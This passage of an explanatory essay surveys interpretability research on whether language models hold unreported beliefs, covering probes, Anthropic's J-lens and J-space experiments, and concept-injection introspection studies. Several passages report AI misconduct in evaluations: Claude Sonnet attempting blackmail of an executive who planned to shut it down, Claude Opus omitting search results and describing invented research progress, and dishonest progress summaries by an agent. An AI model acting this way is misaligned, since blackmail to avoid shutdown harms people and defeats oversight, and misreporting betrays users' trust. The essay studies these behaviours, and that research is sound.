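However, a model's output can contain more information than its answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. (The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen valid conclusion scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one, so 0.5 is chance.)

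The researchers then looked at the scores from which the model picks its answer. It answers "yes" if

m = score("yes") − score("no") > 0

This margin m had an AUC of 0.887 without any probe. It was usually higher for valid conclusions, but it was above zero for all 1,200. Moving the threshold from 0 to about 2.9 raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mostly by shifting the margins down.

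Qwen had usable information, but its threshold for answering "yes" was far too low, the reverse of the cautious observer who hardly ever reports a light. Four examples were enough to get much of that information into its answers, so it would be wrong to call the information inaccessible. If the model had a hidden belief, the probe would do well while the margin stayed near chance. In the 8B version, however, the probe's AUC was only 0.008 higher than the margin's.

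Villuri and colleagues used artificial tasks and models of at most 8 billion parameters. Their explanation also doesn't cover everything that Gekhman and colleagues found, because the probe in that study did better than scoring answers by the probability of "True". Still, anyone who claims that a model has a hidden belief should first check its output probabilities.

### Surface features

A probe's accuracy also means little if a classifier that never sees the activations does as well. When Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions, a classifier using ten visible features, such as length and format, predicted which were correct. In the 4B model, that classifier's AUC was 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probe. It did well because the models' wrong answers were often fragments.

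In the yes-or-no task, a probe without the premises still had an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 with them, so much of the signal came from how plausible a conclusion sounded. Without the premises, the probe reached 0.933 on conclusions made false by a negation, but only 0.592 on conclusions that just swapped who did what to whom. A probe with the premises reached 0.915 on those swapped conclusions, so the model did encode something about validity, though less than the overall score suggested.

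A crude rule that prefers answers repeating a word from the question would match the probe on the Volvo question. Both correct answers contain "Volvo", which is in the question, and none of the wrong ones do, so the rule would rank all eight pairs correctly. This is unlikely to explain the study's overall result, since a book's title rarely names its author, but it makes the Volvo case weaker evidence than it looks.

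### Encoded and used information

If a probe passes these tests, the model encodes the information. Testing whether the model uses it requires changing the activations.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, did this with a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B, which they had instructed to answer factual questions falsely. They used a second network to break the activations into features, then ranked the features twice, first by how closely they aligned with the probe and then by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to them. Only 2 features appeared in the top 16 of both rankings.

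Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The probe-only features had a much larger effect on the probe's reading. A probe can therefore get much of its reading from features that hardly affect the answer, even when, as here, the probe's direction as a whole does affect the answer.

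In a test on 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. If Gemma's denials had depended on a belief that the statements were true, removing that belief should have made "True" more likely. The opposite happened, so the features may simply promote the word "True".

### Other phrasings and contexts

A probe that has found a belief about Paris should still detect it when the sentence is reworded. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe testing an earlier probe that was over 80% accurate on common facts. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports a larger drop for a direction meant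 to track honesty. Its AUC was at least 0.9997 on the original questions and between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrases.

When a probe fails, the cause may be the model rather than the probe. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested how well true and false statements can be separated as they become less like the model's training text, and concluded that the model's representations rely on superficial resemblance to that text. If so, the model may lack a stable belief for any probe to find.

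A change of context can also reveal that a probe has learned the wrong thing. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game in which the prompt states a secret value of 0 or 1, and the model should tell the truth to an ally and the opposite to a rival. With an ally, the true value is also the answer the game calls for, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either. In a Gemma model trained to play the game, such a probe had an AUC of 0.006 with rivals, meaning it ranked the values almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. The second result shows that the model's activations still encoded the true value, though the first alone would have suggested otherwise. What they encoded may be only a copy of the value in the prompt, and Jayabahu makes no claim about whether the model believes or uses it.

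The Volvo probe may have a similar problem. Its positive training examples were answers that were both correct and the model's own, so it could have learned to detect which answer the model prefers. Its low score for "BMW", the model's preferred answer, is evidence against this.

A probe's readings can also change within a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that models may represent information as factual at the start and as non-factual at the end, or the reverse. Either the model changes what it takes to be true, or the direction the probe reads changes its meaning. Either way, a reading from one point in the conversation doesn't show what the model believes at another.

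### Whether the state was there in time

Suppose someone tells a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE", then later asks for the number. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* shows why the answer may not reveal an earlier choice. If the sampling temperature is zero until the last reply, every run is identical up to that point. If the model then answers 7 in one run and 3 in another, it can't have settled on either number beforehand. The paper uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of assuming that it had.

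Probes can lead to the same mistake. In the Volvo study, the probe read activations from a text that already contained the candidate answer. Its high score for "Volvo Buses" suggests that Gemma could recognise the right answer when given it, but doesn't show that Gemma represented that answer while writing "BMW". People often recognise a name they couldn't recall, which doesn't mean they had it in mind all along. To show that a model believed one thing while saying another, researchers need a probe reading from the run in which the model gave its answer.

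Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, studied nine models as they wrote out their reasoning on seven sets of problems. At each step, they estimated from the activations whether the model had settled on the correct answer, and checked whether the text had stated it yet. The estimate and the text agreed on 61.9% of steps on average, but the figure ranged from 4% to 92% depending on the model and task. In most of the mismatches, the estimate had stopped changing while the model went on writing. (The paper calls these "confabulated steps", yet another use of the word.) So a model that hasn't stated its answer halfway through a text may still state it later.

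### What else a belief requires

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling a representation belief-like, all of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

The first requirement is accuracy. The probe's readings should mostly be true on subjects where the model ought to be right, because the model's beliefs are supposed to help explain its success. Accuracy alone isn't enough, since a probe that detects "true and easy to check online" would do as well on the usual test sentences as one that detects "true".

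Coherence requires readings to agree across rewordings, negations and combinations of sentences. The Volvo probe doesn't do well here. It scored "Volvo Buses" much higher than "Volvo", although both are correct.

Uniformity requires the same method of reading a model's beliefs to work across subjects, from cities to arithmetic. Herrmann and Levinstein defend this standard partly because it makes beliefs easier for researchers to find. They accept that a model could track truth in different ways for different subjects, so a lack of uniformity is a weaker reason to deny that it has beliefs.

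The last standard, use, requires the model to rely on the representation as it would on a belief. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain, and researchers alter its activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false. If the model now recommends holding a newspaper overhead instead, that is evidence of use. Such tests are hard to design in general because a belief's effect depends on other factors, such as the model's aims, since true beliefs can help a model either tell the truth or mislead. But an unconscious belief by definition guides behaviour, so a claim to have found one needs some evidence of use.

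### A readable state that guided nothing

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, provide a case where this evidence is missing. People tend to take more risks after a loss on paper than after one they have settled, or "realized". To see whether a model uses the same distinction, Walsh and Barkett gave Gemma 3 4B 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether an outcome was still open or already settled. They averaged the activations for each kind at layer 18 and took the difference:

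v = mean(realized) − mean(paper)

This direction also separated the two kinds of prompt in new examples, including some written by another model, though less clearly when the prompt asked for a bet.

Gemma seemed not to report what the direction encoded. When asked to label scenarios as "realized" or "paper", it correctly labeled only about one in six of the realized ones. Someone following the four-step inference might conclude that Gemma unconsciously believed those outcomes were settled.

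Walsh and Barkett then added multiples of v to the activations while Gemma chose a bet of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a level of risk from 1 to 5. If Gemma's choices depended on v, pushing towards "realized" and pushing towards "paper" should have moved them in opposite directions. The median change was zero for both choices at every strength, and the average bet rose by 7 to 15 francs whichever way they pushed. Pairs of prompts that differed more along v also did not tend to differ more in the bets they produced (the correlation was 0.07).

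There is no evidence that the state the researchers found guided Gemma's bets, but this doesn't prove that Gemma never uses the distinction. The researchers changed one layer at one position, and about a quarter of the prompts gave no usable comparison. Adding v did raise the share of scenarios that Gemma labelled "realized" from 14% to 20%, although a mistake in the prompts makes that test unreliable.

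Without such evidence, the word "inaccessible" doesn't apply, because nobody has shown that there is a belief to report. A tree's rings encode its age, but the tree doesn't have an inaccessible belief about how old it is. The prompts included whether each outcome was settled, so it isn't surprising that the activations contained some of this information. Gemma's wrong labels may just be mistakes about what it had read, in which case a better question wouldn't uncover a hidden belief.

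## Beliefs that go unmentioned until the right question is asked

Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 can continue a text with lines of equal width and break its own lines in about the right place. To do so, it has to keep track of the line length. But Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found no trace of that number in the part of the model's activations that its reports mainly draw on. When they asked for the length of a line, the number appeared there and the model gave it correctly. Line length guides what Claude writes, whereas Gemma's distinction between settled and open outcomes had no visible influence on its bets. Claude also needs only one direct question to report the line length.

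### The Jacobian lens

The researchers wanted to find states that dispose a model to say a certain word, immediately or later. A small change in the activations at one layer spreads through the later layers and alters the final activations, from which the model computes how likely each next word is. The effect of a small change is nearly proportional to its size, so a table of numbers called a Jacobian can describe the effect. Each entry measures how much one final activation changes when one activation at the earlier layer changes.

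The Jacobian for a single text depends partly on what the model happens to be doing in that text. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged it over a thousand texts, and over every position t in a text and every position t′ from there on:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t

Here h(t) is the list of activations at position t in the layer they want to read, and h_final(t′) is the list at position t′ at the end of the model. Each layer has its own J. To read an activation h with this Jacobian lens, or J-lens, they compute

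lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

Multiplying h by J estimates what h would contribute to the model's final activations in an average context. The function norm rescales the result, the model's own table W converts it into a score for each word or word piece, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Sorting by probability gives a ranked list of the words that h tends to make the model say.

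For example, Sonnet completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The lens detected the word "spider" in the middle layers, although it appears in neither the sentence nor the answer.

The lens also gives each word a direction in the activations, its J-lens vector, and the researchers can swap one word for another. If V holds the vectors for "spider" and "ant", and c holds the amount of each in h, then

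h̃ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

exchanges the two amounts (σ puts them in the opposite order) and leaves the rest of h as it was. After this swap, Sonnet answered "6".

The J-lens has more vectors than an activation has numbers, so together its vectors can reproduce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space more narrowly, as the activations that a few J-lens vectors, usually 25 at most, can produce when added with positive weights. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest such sum, and subtracting it from the activation leaves the remainder. The J-space part never accounted for more than a tenth of the variance in the activations. The lens gave mostly noise in the first third of the model and mainly the next word in the last few layers.

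### How much a report depends on the J-space

To test whether reports depend specifically on the J-space, the researchers needed to represent a concept without using the lens. They recorded Sonnet's activations just before it responded to a request such as "Tell me about soccer", and subtracted the average activations for 100 other concepts. They then split the resulting pattern into its J-space part and the remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the pattern's variance.

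Next they asked Sonnet to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped its choice for another item from the same category. They did this for fourteen categories and counted how often the new item was among the model's five most likely answers.

| What the researchers swapped | New item in the top five |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors of the two words | 88% |
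| The J-space part of the two patterns | 59% |
| The remainder of the two patterns | 5% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held at its original values | 0% |

The researchers scaled all the changes to the same size, so size does not explain why the J-space part had a larger effect. The last row indicates that even the remainder's small effect passed through the J-space.

The lens selects directions for their effect on the model's output, so the J-space was bound to have some advantage in a test of that output. But the size of the advantage was not guaranteed, and a similar test on reasoning gives some independent support. In 90 questions like the one about the spider, swapping the J-space part of the unspoken middle step changed the final answer to match the new step in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of cases, or 6% when the J-space was held fixed.

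A training experiment points the same way. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to voice ethical principles if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. They tested it without interruption on transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug and now had to summarise its progress. The training lowered its average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing ethics-related words from its J-space raised the score back to 0.22, but made no difference to the original model. So training that changed what Haiku would say if asked to reflect also changed how it behaved without being asked. On a second test, removing such words undid only part of the improvement.

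### Line width, language and part of speech

The line-width experiment used eleven passages and three tasks. Sonnet had to continue the passage, or say how long its lines were, or give only the first letter of that number. The researchers also swapped every number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties. For one passage, the results were:

| Task | Numbers in the J-space | Sonnet's answer | Answer after the swap |
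|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | Breaks the line in about the right place | Unchanged |
| Give the length | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give its first letter | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

Sonnet did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial, and the other passages showed the same pattern. In the last task it never wrote a number, so the numbers in the J-space can't have been there just because it was about to say one.

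The unchanged line break adds little to this evidence, because a swap exchanges the amounts of two words and has no effect if the J-space contains neither. The absence of numbers is still informative, since the lens found them in the other two tasks.

The experiment leaves open whether the reported number comes from the same state that places the line breaks. Sonnet still has the passage in its input and could measure the line again when someone asks. To test this, researchers would have to alter the state that controls the line breaks and see whether the reported length also changes. If Sonnet does measure again, its answer shows that it can find out the length, which is a little different from reporting a state it already had. People may well report their beliefs in the same way, though.

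The researchers gave Sonnet eight passages without naming their language, and swapped its internal representation of the language for that of another, such as Spanish for French. When they asked what language the Spanish passage was in, Sonnet then answered French. The swap also changed its answers to questions that required knowing the language. Sonnet named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author who wrote in it, and the franc instead of the peseta as the currency before the euro. But Sonnet still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and still noticed a French sentence that the researchers had inserted.

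"Spanish" was in the J-space during all of these tasks, so its presence there doesn't show that a task depends on it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares continuing the passage to speaking grammatically all day without thinking about grammar. The result is harder to interpret because the researchers made the swap only on the words of the question. Sonnet may have continued in Spanish because it took the language from the passage, where the J-space was intact.

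The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position, except those for words the model was likely to say next. Sonnet could still judge whether a text was positive or negative and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But its accuracy on questions with an unspoken middle step fell almost to zero when they removed the vectors across most of the middle layers.

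In the part-of-speech task, Sonnet read a passage that broke off where an adjective had to follow. When asked for the next word, it answered "unacceptable", which is an adjective, but the word "adjective" was not among the lens's top ten at any point in the passage. When asked what part of speech would come next, Sonnet answered correctly, and "adjective" appeared there at three points. The researchers found the same for tense, and much the same for British or American spelling, formality, tone, and whether a clause needed a singular or plural. These are single examples, so they don't establish how often this happens.

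In a further experiment, the researchers built a probe for tense and removed its J-space part. Sentences in the past tense raised the probe's reading by about six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the lens's list. In the earlier example, though, "past" entered the J-space as soon as the question was about when the events took place. Someone who had only the probe and the model's output might therefore wrongly conclude that Sonnet had an inaccessible belief about the tense.

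### Unreported, not loaded and impossible to load

Call a piece of information loaded while it is in the J-space. A model may then fail to mention it in three quite different situations:

| Situation | Example | Effect of a suitable question |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded but unreported | The language of a passage that the model is continuing | The model reports what was already loaded |
| Not currently loaded | The line width of a passage that the model is continuing | The information enters the J-space and the model reports it |
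| Impossible to load | None in these experiments | None |

Information would be inaccessible only if it could not be loaded. The lens can show whether something is loaded at a given moment, but not whether another question would load it. If a probe finds a belief missing from the J-space, researchers still have to ask about it in several ways before concluding that it is inaccessible.

Loaded information can guide a model's behaviour whether or not the model mentions it. In one test, Sonnet worked as an email assistant and discovered that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-space early on. The researchers ran the test 180 times unchanged and 180 times with such words removed from J-space. With the words removed, Sonnet said the situation was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13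 runs, up from 0. So the suspicion that the scenario was staged affected both what Sonnet said and what it did.

One case involving Claude Opus 4.5 looks more like withholding. The model searched for recent interpretability research, and an auditor returned fabricated results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. As Opus read them, its J-space contained "fake", "injection" and "fraud". Its reply omitted these results and described invented research progress instead. When the user asked whether it had seen them, "honest" and "disclosure" appeared in the J-space. This suggests that Opus recognised the results as fake and could have said so, but the researchers did not test whether this recognition caused the omission.

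Finding p in the J-space doesn't show that the model believes p, however, because the J-space can also hold things the model is merely imagining. When the researchers told Sonnet to imagine that some JavaScript code was written in Python, "python" rose in the J-space, but the reading from a probe for Python code, again without its J-space part, hardly changed.

A question can also put a word in the J-space just by containing it. In one experiment, models copied out a sentence while the rest of the prompt varied. Mentioning a concept put it in the J-space on most trials, almost as often as telling the model to concentrate on it. Telling the model not to think about the concept had much the same effect. So when a question names p, the appearance of p in the J-space is poor evidence that it came from a state the model already had. Asking for the width of a line avoids this problem because the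 question doesn't contain the number.

A belief may also be absent from the J-space because other content is filling it. When a model read a list of unrelated words, its J-space held only about six of them at a time. When Sonnet had to think about citrus fruits and work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence, the fruit and the answer hardly ever appeared on the same word. The answer came near the top of the lens's list in 95% of trials when the arithmetic was the only extra task, but in 72% when Sonnet also had to think about a concept. A belief that a model would report at another time may therefore not enter the J-space while the model is working on something difficult.

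### The steps of a longer sum

The lens can also show the steps of a calculation. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly gave 49 as the answer to (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The number 21 reached the top of the lens's list about 71% of the way through the model, 42 followed around 79%, and 49 appeared only in the last few layers. The researchers checked this order by changing each number in the activations one layer at a time. Changing 21 altered the answer only around 71%, and changing 42 did so around 79%, so the model was using these values when they appeared.

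In Sonnet, the researchers swapped individual words and numbers in the same sum:

| Swap | Expected answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 21 for 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 | Becomes the most likely answer |
| 42 for 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 | Becomes the most likely answer |
| "doubled" for "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 | Becomes the most likely answer |
| The 7 for another number | Depends on the number | More likely, but 49 stays ahead |
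| The 4 or the 17 for another number | Depends on the number | Almost no effect |

The number 63 led to different answers depending on what it replaced, so Sonnet was calculating with it and not just repeating it. The model had also combined "times" and "2" into the idea of doubling.

A model with these contents in its J-space has the information it needs to report truthfully that it got 21, doubled it to 42 and added 7. But the researchers never asked Sonnet or Opus how they had done the sum. Even a correct answer would have been weak evidence of introspection, because anyone who can do the sum would list the same steps without looking inward.

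The values also don't explain how the model got from one to the next, much as Nisbett and Wilson's acquaintance could report an intermediate result but not how he had reached it. The number 21 appeared in Sonnet's J-space already computed, and the researchers concluded that the model added 4 and 17 outside it. Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribed this kind of step when it explained 36 + 59. It is too early to conclude that models can report the results of their additions but not how they add, because nobody has checked whether a question about the method would load anything into the J-space. The line widths were also missing from it until someone asked for them.

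### A trait stored in two formats

In Qwen3-32B, an open model, the format in which information is stored can determine which questions it helps to answer. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, gave the model lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." They found that the activations on the words about Bob encode both Bob's trait and Alice's, in different directions, which they call the current-entity slot and the prior-entity slot. Alice's tallness is therefore in the current-entity slot on the words about her and in the prior-entity slot on the words about Bob.

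To see what the copy on Bob's words does, they took activations from a list in which Alice was tall and put them into one in which she was funny. Changing Alice's own words made the model answer that someone on the list was tall. Changing Bob's words had virtually no effect, although a probe could read Alice's trait from them. They used similar interventions, with 200 trials each, for other questions:

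| Question | Does changing the copy on Bob's words affect the answer? |
|---|---|
| Is anyone on the list tall? | Almost not at all |
| What is the tall character's name? | No |
| Who came after Alice? | Yes |
| Do any neighbouring characters have opposite traits? | Yes |

For the last question, Bogdan and Lindsey took a direction representing that the previous character was uncool and added it to the words describing Bob as cool. This made the model more likely to report a conflict. In another experiment, adding such directions made no difference when the model recited the list. They compare this to blindsight, because the model reacts to information it can't state, but they warn against over-anthropomorphising.

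Gurnee and colleagues also compare line width to blindsight, but the comparison fits less well there. The blindsight patient D.B. still said he saw nothing when researchers asked him directly, while Sonnet answered a direct question with the right number. The prior-entity slot is a closer parallel because the model doesn't use it to answer a direct question about Alice's trait.

Even so, the copy of Alice's trait in the words about Bob isn't an inaccessible belief. In an ordinary text, the model can report that Alice is tall from the words about her, so only one copy of the information is unavailable. A researcher who had examined only the words about Bob could have mistaken that copy for a belief the model couldn't express. And since the copy affects answers about conflicts, a series of questions about which traits clash with Bob's might recover Alice's trait indirectly.

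The restriction may also be weaker in newer models. Bogdan and Lindsey tested sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", which push a model to attach two relationships to the word "food". Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance on questions about who did what, and several much larger open models also made frequent mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were mostly right. The tests didn't let the models reason in writing, where they could have split each sentence into two.

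### What the lens can miss

The J-lens finds only concepts that the model can write as a single token. "Blackmail" showed up as "black", and "Volvo Buses" would appear at best as separate pieces. Gurnee and colleagues tried a second method that builds directions for longer words from passages where the model is about to say them. It recovered "blackmail" in full, but it sometimes gave the final answer at layers where the J-lens still showed the steps towards it.

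A more serious problem for research on beliefs is that the lens produces a list of words without showing how they fit together. Unlike a belief, such a list can't be true or false. If "Volvo", "BMW" and "bus" were all in the J-space, the model might take either Volvo or BMW to be the maker, or it might be comparing the two.

Some working states may also not match the J-lens vectors. When the researchers swapped number words in simple questions about numbers, none of 48 attempts at normal strength changed the answer as intended, while 42 of 48 swaps between countries did. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or the lens has the wrong directions for them. This is less of a concern for the line-width result, because the lens did detect the larger numbers involved.

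The lens relies on an average over a thousand ordinary texts. A state that the model can put into words only in answer to an unusual question would have little effect on that average, so the lens might place it outside the J-space even though the model could report it. This is another reason not to treat everything outside the J-space as inaccessible. Gurnee and colleagues also don't know how information enters the J-space, so nobody can predict which question would bring a given belief into it, or rule out that some question would.

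### The global workspace and outside checks

Gurnee and colleagues interpret the J-space through global workspace theory, which holds that information in the brain becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many specialised systems can read. According to the theory, the workspace has limited room and information enters it abruptly, an effect called ignition. The researchers looked for ignition by feeding Sonnet mixtures of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In the early layers, the activations followed the proportions of the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the model's layers, they settled on one country or the other. Activations outside the J-space also settled, but somewhat later and less sharply.

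The researchers also adapted a psychological test in which people try to avoid saying a word that something has just brought to mind. People can say such a word without being conscious of what prompted it, but deliberately avoiding it is thought to require conscious knowledge. Sonnet read sentences that hinted at a country, such as France, and was told to name that country in some trials and a different one in others. When the researchers removed "France" from the early part of the J-space, Sonnet could still name the country, but when told to name a different one, it answered "France" about five times as often. So a correct answer to a direct question doesn't by itself show that all of the J-space was involved.

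The parallel with the brain is incomplete. According to the theory, the brain's workspace depends on loops that feed activity back to earlier areas, while information in a language model passes through the layers once for each word. The paper takes no position on whether models have experiences. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, commented on earlier drafts, and Anthropic invited commentaries on the work from experts in neuroscience, philosophy and interpretability.

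The J-space paper's experiments all used Anthropic's own models, whose weights are not public, and several of the most relevant experiments used only a handful of passages. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier results from other groups that are consistent with parts of their account. Wendler and colleagues found intermediate steps close to English when models processed other languages, and Janiak and colleagues found sharp boundaries between representations in the middle layers, but neither result concerns loading on demand. Bogdan and Lindsey's study used an open model, but it isn't an independent check because both also co-wrote the J-space paper.

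Anthropic has released code for the lens, and the website Neuronpedia offers a demonstration on open models. Outside researchers can repeat the line-width experiment with more passages and on models from other developers. They could also ask new questions, including how the model decides where to break a line.

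## Testing whether self-reports depend on the states they describe

To learn whether a report comes from a state, such as the one Claude uses to place its line breaks, researchers have to change that state, keep the text the same, and see whether the report changes too. If it does, the report is grounded. These experiments also give the most direct estimate of the consultation rate.

Suppose researchers plant a state in a model, and the model correctly reports it in a share H of the trials. When they plant nothing, it gives the same report in a share F. If the model consults the planted state with probability r and otherwise answers as it would have done anyway, then H = r + (1 − r)F, and so

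r = (H − F) / (1 − F)

For example, a model that gives the report in 60% of trials with the state and 20% of trials without it has a consultation rate of 0.5.

### Concept injection

Lindsey used concept injection on nine Claude models. To get the pattern for a concept such as dust, Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. As in the similar tests on Qwen and Gemma, the prompt explained that researchers could inject "thoughts" and asked the model to report any. In some trials, Lindsey added the pattern to one layer's activations from just before the question to the end of the reply.

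A reply counted as a success only if it made sense, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. Without the requirement on order, a model that had started writing about dust could have inferred from its own text that dust was the injected concept.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time in tests with 50 randomly chosen words, at the best layer and injection strength. The other models did worse. None of the nine models claimed to detect an injection in 100 trials without one. Models without assistant training often raised false alarms, and none of them detected real injections at a higher rate than it raised false alarms.

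These figures put r for Opus 4.1 at about 0.2. This could mean that Opus can access every concept and consults each one a fifth of the time, or that it always consults the same fifth of the concepts and can't access the rest. In the first case, a missing report is weak evidence that the concept was inaccessible, while in the second it is conclusive. The formula gives the same result in both cases because it estimates the share of accessible states multiplied by r. Lindsey found that Opus failed to detect some concepts at strengths that were sufficient for others, and that it did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Access therefore probably differs between concepts, and testing each one many times would show by how much.

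Several controls make a simple bias towards "yes" unlikely. The same injections didn't make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often to unrelated questions. The model might also have claimed a detection only because doing so let it mention the concept, so Lindsey tried a version that invited it to talk about any concept if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

The wording of the question made a large difference. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining injections, an injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of the 50 replies hinted at the right concept. So there is no single consultation rate, even for one model and one kind of state.

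Some failures were also only partial. After an injection of "ocean", one reply was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The state clearly affected the answer, but the reply counts as a failure, like any other denial.

### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey proposes four criteria that a model's description of its own state has to meet:

- Accuracy: the description is true.
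- Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
- Internality: this influence doesn't pass through the model's own output. A model that has just answered "BMW" could say that it believes BMW makes the Volvo B58 simply by reading its answer.
- Metacognitive representation: the model registers that it is in the state before it puts this into words, and doesn't merely turn the state into a word.

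The injection experiment tests the first two criteria directly, because researchers know what they planted and can compare trials with and without it. The rule that detection must come first addresses the third. The evidence for the last criterion is indirect. A pattern for dust might lead a model to say "dust" without any further step, but it is harder to see how the pattern would lead it to say "yes, I detect an injected thought". Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments don't directly show that models have the representations this criterion requires.

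Estimating the consultation rate requires the first three criteria. The fourth matters less here, because a model that put its beliefs directly into words would still be reporting them.

### Whether to report and what to report

Lindsey's experiment doesn't show which parts of a model produce its reports. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) looked for them among attention heads, the units of an attention layer that fetch information from other positions in the text. The researchers showed three open models a list of ten words and injected a concept at one of the words or at none. The model had to name the affected position or answer "none". The researchers analyzed only the first word of the answer, so the model had no earlier output of its own to draw on.

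The researchers found that a group of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers influences whether the model reports a position at all, while one or two "router heads" in a later layer influence which position it names. They tested this by resetting heads to their values from a run without an injection, or by copying in values from a run with one.

| | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
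| Names the right position after an injection | 54% | 44% | 66% |
| Answers "none" without an injection | 89% | 63% | 88% |
| Answers "none" after an injection | 38% | 25% | 24% |
| The same, with gate heads reset | 82% | 61% | 81% |
| The same, with gate heads reset and router heads from an injected run | 76% | 54% | 74% |

The last row matters most for silent beliefs, because the router heads had information about a position but the models still mostly answered "none". When the researchers took the gate heads' values from an injection at one position and the router heads' values from an injection at another, the models named the router heads' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%. So a model can have the content of a report and still fail to give it. However, the researchers produced these cases by altering the models, so these cases don't show how often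 an ordinary "none" has the same cause.

Zou and colleagues take the gating as indirect evidence of metacognitive representation, because information about the position wasn't enough to produce a report. The gating does suggest that a separate step determines whether the model reports. But a simple threshold could do this without representing the model's state as a state.

If false alarms are spread evenly over the ten positions, the formula gives r = 0.54 for Qwen, 0.42 for Llama and 0.66 for Gemma. All three are far above the 0.2 for Claude Opus 4.1, a much more capable model, probably because the tests differed. The researchers searched the models' English vocabulary and kept the 300 concepts each model had located best, whereas Lindsey chose words at random. The researchers also injected patterns into one of the first few layers, at three to six times the size of the activations there.

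Size alone wasn't enough, though. Random patterns of the same size led to the right position in less than 1% of trials for Qwen, 7% for Llama and none for Gemma. For concepts that the models located well, the main changes reaching the gate heads were only about 1.1 to 1.2 times as large as for concepts they located badly. But the gate heads' queries, which help determine which positions a head attends to, responded to those changes 1.2 to 1.8 times as strongly. A model may therefore fail to report even a strong state because it has no heads suited to reading it.

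### Odd prompts and odd states

Singh and colleagues tested whether models recognise an injection as internal or only notice that something is unusual. They added trials that had no injection but whose prompt told the model, for example, that it was obsessed with a certain concept.

Llama 3.1 70B seemed to do better than the Claude models had when it could answer only that there had been an injection or that nothing had happened, but it also called many of the obsession prompts injections. When it could also answer that the text had been changed, its answers were close to chance. Gemma 3 27B couldn't distinguish the two kinds of trial either and mostly answered that nothing had happened. Results also varied widely between concepts and depended on the wording of the prompts.

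In a related control, Zou and colleagues replaced one of the ten words with the word for the concept and injected nothing. The models named that position in only 1% to 11% of trials, which makes it unlikely that they were just reacting to an odd word. However, an unrelated word in a list is much less strange than an instruction to be obsessed with something, and the models had no option for reporting a change in the text.

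Both sides agree that the reports depend on the injection, but they disagree about whether detecting an anomaly counts as introspection. Zou and colleagues think it can be the first stage of introspection, while Singh and colleagues require a second process that represents the first. For silent beliefs, the more pressing issue is that a belief usually isn't an anomaly. In a conversation about the B58, a representation of Volvo Buses would fit the context, so a mechanism that detects only anomalies would miss it.

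### What the text gives away

Other experiments use states that arise naturally as a model reads. Ji-An and colleagues showed Llama models first-person sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", each with a label computed from the model's activations. The models then labeled new sentences with accuracy well above chance, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that the models could monitor their own activations.

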